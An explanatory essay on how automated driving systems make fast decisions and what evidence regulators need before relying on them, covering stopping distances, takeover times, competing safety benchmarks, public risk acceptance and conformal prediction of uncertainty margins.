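# Trusting machines to make critical decisions at speed, and the evidence needed before people rely on them

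## What it means to rely on a machine that decides at speed

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving, within stated conditions, with no person supervising it. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. On November 11, 2026, however, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into active construction zones, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026).

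The count and the order can both be sound, because a crash rate is an average over miles already driven, while the order concerned what the cars might do next in one kind of place. People who license, insure or ride in such a machine need to know how it reaches its decisions, what can mislead it, and how little time anyone has to correct it.

### The driving loop

A machine drives by repeating four steps many times a second: sense, predict, plan and act. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design. Perception software uses raw sensor data to work out what is nearby, where it is and how fast it is moving. Prediction software forecasts how the scene will change over the next several seconds. Planning software picks a path and a speed that fit those forecasts, and control software turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

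Suppose a cyclist is coming up behind a double-parked van. Perception has to detect both, prediction has to allow for the cyclist swinging out into the lane, and planning has to slow the car enough to leave room. If perception misses the cyclist, the car can still hit them even when prediction and planning work correctly.

European law divides the same work differently. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) separates operational functions (emergency reactions and small, continuous corrections of steering and speed) from tactical functions, such as choosing a speed or deciding whether to overtake. The distinction is useful when something goes wrong, because a car can hold its lane to the centimetre and still drive into a stretch of road that workers have closed.

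Many newer systems merge the steps. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an end-to-end system as a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into control commands. The argument for merging is that separate modules can each do well on their own tests but work badly together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of perception modules tuned to raise detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. However, merging also leaves an examiner with fewer intermediate results to look at.

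Waymo's design lies in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned components that exchange dense numerical codes but also produce explicit objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer that checks each planned trajectory. This kind of check, which runs while the vehicle drives and can reject or override the main system's plan, is called a runtime monitor.

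### Who drives, and where

The term "self-driving car" covers two different products. In one, the car steers and brakes while a person watches the road, ready to step in. In the other, nobody has to watch, and the driver's seat may be empty. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The supervised product is Level 2, and Waymo's taxis, which are the unsupervised kind, are Level 4. NHTSA, the American vehicle-safety regulator, summarizes the difference as "You Drive, You Monitor" versus "System Drives, You Ride".

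Level 3 is an awkward middle case because the system drives unsupervised but may ask the person behind the wheel to take over. Such cars are very rare, and Level 5, which would mean driving anywhere in all conditions, does not exist. FAME's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2024), an entry in a European glossary, uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels strictly describe features rather than vehicles, since a feature may be switched off or unavailable.

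A Level 4 system may drive only under the conditions its builders designed it for, which cover roads, speeds, weather and times. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, and they can be very narrow. For example, the European rules for automated valet parking cap the speed at 30 km/h and restrict the system to parking areas.

Regulators also grant and withdraw approval for the conditions in which a machine may operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved wider operating conditions for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento, on November 21, 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026).

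Evidence gathered under one set of conditions may not apply under another. The IIHS study covers 2021 to 2024, so it does not include the freeway trips that Waymo began offering passengers in California in November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*).

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" covers several things that an assessor has to distinguish. Trust itself is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a wrong decision could cause harm. Trustworthiness is how well the system performs, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Reliance is acting on trust, for example by getting into the back seat of a driverless car or signing a permit.

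People can trust a machine more than it deserves. IIHS says that many drivers of Level 2 cars trust the technology too much, and that the monotony of supervising it makes their attention wane. People can also trust a machine too little, as when someone turns down a driverless ride and takes a more dangerous one instead. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that people get into these cars expecting them to work perfectly, and that people shouldn't expect this.

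A pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless car relies on it as much as a passenger does, but unlike the passenger, she didn't choose to. In effect, the official who signed the car's permit made that choice for her, which is a good reason to hold the official to a higher standard of evidence than a passenger's gut feeling.

### Three sources of uncertainty

A driverless car acts on an estimate of the world, and that estimate can be wrong because the sensing is noisy, because the situation is unlike the training data, or because no instrument can measure other people's intentions. These sources of error need different remedies.

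Noise is the problem most familiar to engineers. Waymo combines three kinds of sensor because their strengths differ. Lidar times reflected laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture, day or night. Cameras can pick out traffic lights and construction zones from hundreds of metres away. Radar measures distance and speed, even in rain, fog and snow. Satellite positioning can drop out, so the car also matches what its sensors detect against a detailed map. Engineers can measure noise and often reduce it with a better sensor or a longer look. But a longer look takes time, and higher-resolution images, which preserve small cues, take a network longer to process.

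A learned system generalises from examples, so nothing guarantees a sensible output in situations unlike those examples. Waymo illustrates this with a vehicle on fire ahead and a clear lane beside it. Geometry alone would allow the car to drive past. For such cases, the company adds a slower model, trained on images and text, which can prompt the car to take another route or turn around. Better sensors would help little, because the existing ones already detect the burning vehicle well, but the fast part of the system may not interpret the fire as a hazard. A network can also be wrong with high confidence about something absent from its training data, so a low confidence score is not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations.

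Other people are also hard to predict, and a driver edging out of a side street may not yet have decided whether to wait or go. Even perfect sensors and unlimited training data would not remove this uncertainty, which is why Waymo's software predicts many possible paths for other road users. The practical remedy is to drive so that the car can cope with several of these paths, usually by going slower or keeping further away.

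A machine driving through roadworks can face several problems at once. Low sun washes out the cones, the layout matches nothing in the training data, and a worker raises an arm, which could mean stop or could be a wave to a colleague.

### What speed does to a mistake

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts: the stretch it covers before the brakes act and the stretch it covers while they act. For speed *v*, response time *t* and deceleration *a*, the total is

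*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

The distance a vehicle travels before braking grows in proportion to its speed, and the braking distance grows with the square of its speed. As an example, we can assume a response time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², which is a hard stop on a dry road. The response time is realistic for a person. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021), a study of collisions between vehicles hidden from each other, gives a typical range of 0.8 to 2.5 seconds and a mean between 1.3 and 1.5 seconds.

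Machines also take time to respond. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that a vehicle running Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, took 0.52 seconds on average to get from perception to decision. Passing messages between programs took 0.37 of those seconds. The full delay is longer because the brakes also need time, though a commercial system may well be quicker.

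| Speed | Response time | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 1.5 s | 17 m | 9 m | 26 m |
| 65 mph | 1.5 s | 44 m | 60 m | 104 m |
| 25 mph | 0.52 s | 6 m | 9 m | 15 m |
| 65 mph | 0.52 s | 15 m | 60 m | 75 m |

A car travels 2.6 times as fast at 65 mph as at 25 mph, but given human response time, it needs four times the distance to stop. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so at 65 mph the car hits with nearly seven times as much energy.

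If a truck is stopped 80 metres ahead of a car doing 65 mph, a car with the 1.5-second response is still travelling at about 41 mph when it reaches the truck. With the half-second response, it stops about five metres short. This benefit of a fast machine depends entirely on the machine being right. If the software takes an extra second to determine whether the shape ahead is a truck or a shadow, the car covers another 29 metres and the advantage is gone. Faster computing also cannot shorten the 60 metres the car needs to brake.

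### Why nobody can hand the decision back

As a safeguard, Level 3 systems ask the driver to take over when the car gets into difficulty. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on this handover in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels 79 metres in 2.72 seconds and needs 139 metres to stop once braking distance is included.

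Average takeover times make relying on a driver to take back control look safer than it is. Takeover times have a long tail, as Liang and colleagues stress, so a warning timed for the average driver gives many others too little time. Some evidence is more reassuring. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the mean time was only 1.14 seconds. But earlier research reviewed in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) found that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover is safe, because the driver also has to understand the situation.

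More warning would help, up to a point. In the simulator experiment of *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the takeover request came seven seconds before the car would reach a collision site at 100 km/h. To give that much warning, the system has to recognise the danger from 194 metres away. This isn't always possible. In the 80 simulated collisions of *I Know You Can't See Me*, the two vehicles came into each other's view an average of 1.65 seconds before impact. Drivers may also take very early requests for false alarms.

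All these figures apply only with a licensed driver in the front seat. Waymo's passengers can sit in the back and don't need to know how to drive.

Remote staff cannot make these fast decisions for the car either. Waymo's helpers advise the car but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", the company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). About 70 are on duty worldwide at any time, and Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad.

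Actual remote driving is slower still. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a total delay of about 500 milliseconds on a test vehicle, most of it from the camera and the vehicle's steering mechanism. The remote driver's reaction time adds to that. Remote help suits a car that has already stopped and cannot plan a way forward, but it is too slow for reacting to a truck 80 metres ahead.

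### The order of the questions

Somebody therefore has to assess the machine before it makes a critical decision. The assessor must first decide how safe is safe enough, because no measurement can pass or fail without a standard. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that rules approved by a UN forum in June 2026 require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. The UN regulation is still a draft. According to the United Nations' notice (2026), it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

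Once the assessor has a standard, they can examine whether the machine detects situations it can't handle reliably and allows for other people's mistakes. Early evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and drives with a safety driver on board. Later evidence comes from public roads, where the assessor must also consider how many miles it takes to prove anything and whether the human drivers in the comparison were driving on the same kinds of road.

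The assessor then has to judge whether the evidence forms an argument that an outsider can check, which engineers call a safety case. After approval, each software change or incident may be a reason to decide again. Another question is whether the people who ride in these cars, or walk in front of them, trust them about as much as the evidence warrants.

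## Deciding how safe is safe enough

Most standards for driverless cars compare them with human drivers. But human drivers range from driving examiners to drunk drivers, so whether a system passes can depend on which driver the assessor picks. Before Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, its law commissions, which advise on legal reform, asked for views on three possible benchmarks: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, everyone who replied agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise they disagreed.

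### The standards on offer

The average driver in the same area is the least demanding standard in serious use. Insurers and police forces already hold much of the data needed to calculate it, and a system that beats it will reduce crashes as long as it replaces a typical mix of drivers. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving similarly said the cars should be released only if they were demonstrably safer than human drivers (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, *How safe is safe enough?*, 2021). But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

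The UN rules and the British act both use the standard of a competent and careful driver, which leaves those people out. The British government wants the standard to be no higher than this. It argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that inventing one would delay the cars and their benefits. Some respondents to its earlier call for evidence thought this unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. "Competent and careful" is also vague. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has a more concrete version for assessing automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

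A model driver who is always attentive is harder to beat than a careful person, because even careful people have lapses. *Automated vehicles* mentions one operator that compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who is never distracted or fatigued. No such person exists, so the developer has to simulate the driver's crash record, and the result depends on the developer's assumptions. For example, shortening the model driver's response time from 1.5 seconds to 0.8 takes 20 metres off its stopping distance at 65 mph.

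Others want the cars to be several times safer than people. The public tends to say so in surveys, and one argument for it is that a software flaw is present in every car in a fleet, whereas a bad driver is in only one. But there is no agreed multiple. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, mention proposals from twice to a hundred times as safe and say that these lack a scientific foundation.

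Under the standard of no unreasonable risk, the assessor asks whether the builders have found the hazards and dealt with them as well as anyone could reasonably expect. This doesn't require a comparison with a human driver. A flaw that engineers know about and could cheaply fix may be an unreasonable risk even in a car that rarely crashes. The standard's weakness is that somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and a company and a pedestrian may disagree.

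### What the UN rules require

The rules that the UN forum approved in June 2026 take two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185, the only one still awaiting adoption, falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members may write it into their own law.

The rules combine two of the standards above. A system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules introduce the human comparison only "as a general concept" and attach no crash rate to it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, notes that the rules prescribe no single performance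 metric.

Manufacturers therefore have to say what they mean by a careful driver. Under a July 2026 draft amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain how they determine and apply the concept, allowing for national differences. They may compare the system with a model or data set of human driving (a reference driver), list what careful drivers do and check that the system does it (a behaviour-based approach), or combine the two. The guidance treats neither approach as better. A company that relies on data about a driver population has to select, process and interpret the data appropriately. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a revised version of the amendment from September 2026 and a plan to adopt it in March 2027.

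This flexibility makes sense, because a robotaxi company with millions of driverless miles has different evidence from a carmaker launching its first system. But two companies can then both claim to match a careful driver after passing quite different tests, so an assessor should read the definition before the results.

Britain has chosen the behavioural approach. Its draft principles cover vehicle control, hazard perception, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to road conditions. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves as careful drivers do, the cars collectively will be as safe as careful drivers. This inference from conduct to crash rate needs its own evidence, because a car can behave flawlessly in every test and still crash in situations nobody tested.

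Crash counts, by contrast, miss bad driving that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo told Sataua that the incidents behind California's freeway ban caused no collisions or injuries, so a standard based on crashes alone would not have counted them. But the cars kept driving into closed construction zones, which a careful driver wouldn't do. It seems safest to require both good behaviour and a good crash record.

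### One system, two verdicts

Whether an automated driving system counts as safe enough can depend on which human drivers we compare it with. Suppose human drivers in a city have 4 crashes per million miles, or 2.4 if we exclude impaired and distracted drivers. A system with 3 crashes per million miles would crash less often than the city's drivers overall, but more often than those who are unimpaired and attentive.

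| Standard | Highest passing rate (crashes per million miles) | System with 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 4 | passes |
| 10% better than average | 3.6 | passes |
| Careful driver | 2.4 | fails |
| Four to five times as safe as average | 1.0 to 0.8 | fails |
| 90% better than average | 0.4 | fails |

Over 100 million miles, the system has 300 crashes, where average drivers would have 400 and careful drivers 240. That is 25% fewer than average drivers and 25% more than careful ones. A company could truthfully advertise the first comparison while a regulator refused a permit because of the second.

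Calculating the human benchmark of 2.4 correctly means removing both the crashes and the miles of impaired and distracted drivers. Suppose these drivers account for 10% of the miles. For the overall rate to be 4, they must have 18.4 crashes per million miles, because 0.9 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 18.4 = 4. If an analyst removes their crashes but not their miles, the benchmark drops to 2.16, and a system with a rate of 2.3 would wrongly fail.

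The system's effect on safety also depends on whose driving it replaces. It prevents 15.4 crashes per million miles when it carries people who would otherwise have driven drunk or distracted, but adds 0.6 per million miles when it carries people who would have driven carefully. So a system can be safer than the average driver and still make the roads more dangerous, if mostly careful people switch to it. The British act addresses this by requiring that the principles also aim to make the roads safer overall than they would be without the cars.

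### The case for not waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made the best-known argument for a low safety threshold in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not save more lives in the long term under any of the conditions they explored. The death tolls were comparable in the best case, and waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths in the worst.

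A simplified version of the calculation helps to show why. The number of lives saved in a year is roughly

*L* = *D* × *s* × *b*

where *D* is the number of road deaths there would be without automated cars, *s* is the share of miles that these cars drive, and *b* is the fraction by which their death rate is lower. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Taking 37,000 for *D*, cars that drive 5% of the miles and are 10% safer save 185 lives a year. Cars that drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer save 26,640.

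So the slightly better cars do little good themselves. The argument for introducing them early depends on their later benefits. People take decades to replace their cars, so an early start means more of the traffic is automated later. Kalra and Groves also expect the cars to improve faster the more they drive.

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios that RAND ran. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and drive 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, in 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

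These numbers depend on assumptions, including how much people will drive and how fast ordinary cars will get safer. RAND says the model does not predict how fast automated cars will spread or improve. It also discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and says he had no influence on the peer-reviewed report.

The most important assumption is that the cars need widespread use to improve. Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting might do little harm if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. It looks less implausible now. Waymo's cars did far better than human drivers in the IIHS study, even though they drive a tiny share of American miles. That study covers crashes rather than deaths, and only the places where Waymo operates. Waymo also improved its cars by driving them on public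 roads, so its record doesn't support keeping the cars in the laboratory. It does suggest that there are options between launching nationally when the cars are 10% better than human drivers and banning them until they are 90% better.

### Who bears the risk

Even if the arithmetic is right, it gives only the total harm. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman calls reducing net statistical harm "only the starting point".

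One reason is that the total can fall while the danger to some people rises. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 70 of them people in vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Driverless cars cut the total to 90, with 50 people in vehicles and 40 pedestrians. This is ten lives saved under the formula above, but a third more pedestrians die, and unlike the passengers they get nothing in return. The same could happen to cyclists, or to people in a neighbourhood that the cars pass through but don't serve.

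An assessor can guard against this by requiring the system to meet the standard for each group separately. Waymo shows no sign of such a shift. It claims its cars have 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do, though another company's cars might do worse. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites research from 2018 in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did.

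### What an early death could cost

The other main reply to Kalra and Groves is that self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers would still kill many people, and the public might then turn against all self-driving cars. In the formula, *s* would fall sharply. If a backlash kept the cars off the roads for twenty years, much of the half-million-life advantage of starting early would be lost.

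Some evidence supports this worry. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in an automated vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Between the two polls, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They also describe earlier experiments on betrayal aversion, a special dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect us. People preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, even though the second was safer overall. People may react the same way when a car marketed as a lifesaver kills someone.

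A rise in fear over a few months doesn't show that people would reject the cars for decades. Still, Kalra told RAND that a major backlash could halt the industry. She said the right threshold is probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect, which is much more cautious than the report's headline numbers.

### How much safety people ask for

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, estimated how much risk the public would accept from self-driving vehicles without asking people to name a number. They split 499 people in China into two groups, one considering human-driven vehicles and the other self-driving ones. Each person rated the acceptability of risks such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers then fitted a curve for each group, relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of its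 frequency. They compared the frequencies that the same share of each group would accept to work out how much safer the self-driving vehicles had to be.

The answer was four to five times as safe, or 75% to 80% fewer deaths. The same method gave similar results for 549 people in South Korea. The average ratios there were 5.5 for deaths, 4.0 for injuries and 3.5 for property damage, compared with 4.7, 2.4 and 3.5 in China.

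The ratios are more useful than the absolute risks. Half the Korean respondents accepted about 1 death per 100,000 people a year from human-driven vehicles, but the real figure was 8.5. In China, the real figure was about 90 times what half the respondents accepted. People in both countries travel by road anyway, so they tolerate more risk than they call acceptable in a survey.

In their first survey, Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans more directly how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half were asked about a self-driving car and half about a car with a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, the safety level at which Kalra and Groves wanted to allow such cars onto the roads.

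Part of the explanation is vanity. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves more highly demanded more from the machine. A second survey, of 896 people, used ranks instead of percentages, and the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. (Its wording was a little muddled: the worked example was about percentage reductions in the risk of death, while the answer scale asked for a rank.)

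People's tendency to overrate their own driving doesn't fully explain how safe they want self-driving cars to be. In a third study, of 1,925 online participants, the researchers told half of them that most people overrate their own driving. Those people lowered their self-ratings by about 12 points and demanded less of human drivers, but what they demanded of self-driving cars didn't change significantly. Across the whole sample, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

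The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), the newest study, describes six workshops that gave 84 drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk time to think. Most participants rejected the average driver as a standard. They accepted the careful and competent driver, but only once it was clear that this meant better than average. Some wanted a higher standard, such as a car better than the top 5% of drivers. Participants also tended to assume that a careful driver would have avoided the incidents they discussed, so some who accepted that standard may have wanted near-perfection. The sample was small and not representative. The organisers had also shown a chart that placed the careful driver above the average one, which the researchers say may have increased support for the careful driver standard.

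Most of these people had never used the cars they were asked about. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over that period, even as the cars came into use. Yet Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week. I would therefore treat the surveys as a warning about how people may react to a crash, not as a measurement of the crash rate at which they will stop riding.

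### A higher bar for expansion

Bryan Reimer of MIT thinks human drivers are a reasonable starting benchmark, but not a high enough one for a growing service. "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer," he told Sataua. Taken literally, "magnitudes" means at least a hundred times safer, but Reimer gave no figure and may not have meant one.

One argument for a rising standard is that the number of crashes grows with the number of miles. The hypothetical system with 3 crashes per million miles has 3 crashes a week if its fleet drives a million miles a week, and 300 if it drives 100 million. A flaw that would have caused one crash in the smaller fleet can cause dozens in the larger one before anyone fixes it. Kalra and Groves could answer that the larger fleet also prevents more human crashes, which is true on average if it replaces average drivers. But people see the 300 crashes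 in the news and can't see the ones that were prevented.

A regulator could tighten the safety standard as the fleet grows. It could first license a small fleet that is as safe as a careful driver, then require a lower crash rate before each expansion. The cars would still gain the experience that Kalra and Groves want for them, and fewer people would be at risk if the first assessment was wrong.

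## Checking that the system recognises what it does not know

A careful driver slows down in thick fog because she notices that she can't see far. Similarly, an automated driving system has to quantify how uncertain its estimates are and adjust its driving accordingly. An assessor should check these two abilities separately, because a car can detect a hazard correctly and still drive into it.

### Measuring doubt

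Perception software usually attaches a probability to what it reports, such as a 90% chance that a shape is a pedestrian. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the software is right. For example, of 1,000 shapes labelled "pedestrian, 90%", about 900 should be pedestrians. Engineers can check this on recordings and correct the probabilities if they are too high.

Calibration is an average, so it can hide overconfidence in particular conditions. Suppose the software labels 1,000 shapes as pedestrians, each with 90% confidence. It is right about 95% of the 800 shapes seen in daylight and 70% of the 200 seen at night. That makes 760 plus 140 correct labels, or exactly 900, so the software passes the test even though it is badly overconfident at night.

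Another approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, so the car should treat the answer as doubtful. A variant that takes less computation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tried both on forecasts of highway traffic, using regions meant to contain 95% of the vehicles' true positions. The regions were small for the near future and grew for later moments, as they should, but they contained close to 95% of the true positions only after a further statistical correction.

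Networks trained on the same data have the same gaps. If no training image shows a flooded underpass, all of them may classify one as a wet road.

Engineers can test directly for unfamiliar scenes by measuring how far a new scene lies from the training scenes, usually in the network's internal numerical description of them. However, this distance is an imperfect guide to danger. A van with a strange mural may lie far from anything in the training data and be harmless, while a flooded road can lie close to an ordinary wet one. Someone also has to choose how far from the training data a scene must be before the car reacts. Lowering that threshold makes the car more likely to react to the flood, but also more likely to brake for the mural.

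### Turning past errors into a margin

A planner also needs an estimate of how much room to leave. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a record of past errors into a margin, which can be in metres. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the common version.

Suppose an engineer wants a margin around each forecast that will contain a cyclist's true position two seconds ahead 95% of the time. She trains the forecasting software and makes no further changes to it. She then runs it on recorded drives not used in training, collects 999 forecasts, and measures the distance between each forecast and the cyclist's actual position. She sorts the 999 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 950th. If that error is 1.2 metres, the car should allow for the cyclist being anywhere within 1.2 metres of the forecast.

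This works because of how the errors rank. If the next error comes from the same mix as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 950th is therefore 950 in 1,000. In general, with *n* past errors and an acceptable miss rate *α*, the engineer uses the error with rank

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The forecasts don't have to be good for this to hold, because poor software simply gets a wider margin.

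If a car makes ten forecasts a second, a 95% margin will miss about once every two seconds. Most misses are harmless, because the cyclist moves away from the car or strays only slightly outside the margin. A stricter margin misses less often but requires far more data. For a miss rate of one in a million, the engineer needs at least 999,999 past forecast errors, and with exactly that many, the margin equals the largest of those errors.

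The 95% is also an average over all the samples of past errors the engineer might have collected, so the rate for her own sample may be lower. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) examines corrections for this. In its tests on artificial data with 1,000 past errors, one standard correction made the margin 4% to 22% wider than it needed to be.

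### When new cases stop resembling old ones

The ranking argument depends on new cases resembling old ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probabilities. On the road, the assumption fails whenever a storm arrives or the company opens in a new city.

If the engineer knows a limit on how much new cases will differ from the old ones, she can allow for the change. Under a formula in *A Unified Perspective*, if up to 2% of new cases may be completely different, she should use the 972nd error instead of the 950th. If 5% or more may be different, no finite margin can guarantee 95% coverage. The percentage is hard to know in advance.

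The company can also break the assumption itself. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, note that the whole procedure for choosing a path must stay the same between calibration and use. Strictly speaking, then, a software update that changes how the car chooses its path cancels the guarantee until engineers recalibrate. Widening the margin can also break the assumption. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how other road users respond when a car starts driving more cautiously, so that errors recorded when it drove less cautiously no longer apply. Its remedy is to alternate between driving and recalibrating until the margins settle.

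Gibbs and Candès offer a version that adapts as conditions change. After each forecast, the software checks whether the true outcome fell inside the margin and adjusts the miss rate it aims for:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − errₜ)

Here *α* is the miss rate the engineer wants, *α*ₜ is the working value at step *t*, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The step size *γ*, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005, controls how strongly the software reacts. With a target of 5%, one miss lowers the working value from 0.05 to 0.04525, which moves the margin from the 950th error to the 955th. Each success raises the working value by 0.00025, so undoing one miss takes 19 successes.

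Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run miss rate approaches the target however the data change. With these numbers, the miss rate over the first *T* steps differs from the target by at most 191/*T*, so guaranteeing a difference of no more than one percentage point takes 19,100 steps, or about 32 minutes at ten steps a second. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the original because it covers only the average over the stream of data.

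A car can crash in the first few seconds of a fog bank, before the software has widened its safety margin enough. If the allowed miss rate starts at 5%, it takes eleven misses in a row before the margin becomes unlimited and the planner can't treat any space as free. There is also a delay in detecting each miss, because the software can only score a forecast of where a truck will be in four seconds once those four seconds have passed. At 65 mph, the car travels 116 metres in that time.

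### Tests on driving data

Chang and Ahmed tested the fixed version on 300 drives from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. They calibrated the clearance itself, meaning the gap between the car and everything around it over the next four seconds. Their past "error" is the amount by which the planner overestimated that clearance. Their method treats a whole drive as one case and takes its worst error, because forecasts made a tenth of a second apart are nearly copies of each other. (In this test, each drive supplied only one planning moment.)

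When the planner relied on a single traffic forecast, the method had to subtract 1.43 metres from the estimated clearance. When the planner instead averaged over the worst of many possible forecasts, the subtraction shrank to 0.03 metres because the estimate was already conservative. The share of plans that the method could certify as collision-free rose from 68.7% to 87.3%. The true clearance was at least as large as the certified clearance in 93.3% to 96.7% of cases, against a target of 90%.

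This is a good result, but a tenth of the cases may still miss under that target. The method also could not certify the other 12.7% of plans, many of which may have been safe. A car that braked for every uncertified plan would brake very often.

*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) deliberately tested margins under changed conditions. It set them using trajectories slower than 5 m/s from the nuScenes driving data. The margins held 89.7% of the time on other slow trajectories, against a target of 90%, and 99.8% of the time on 8,644 faster ones, for which they were too cautious. The same results imply that margins set on the fast trajectories would have held less than 90% of the time on the slow ones, so an assessor can't assume that margins will still meet their target when conditions change.

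One way to reduce this problem is to calibrate the system's uncertainty estimates separately for each kind of situation, as *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) does for lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving. This requires enough data for each kind of situation, and the software has to recognise which one the car is in.

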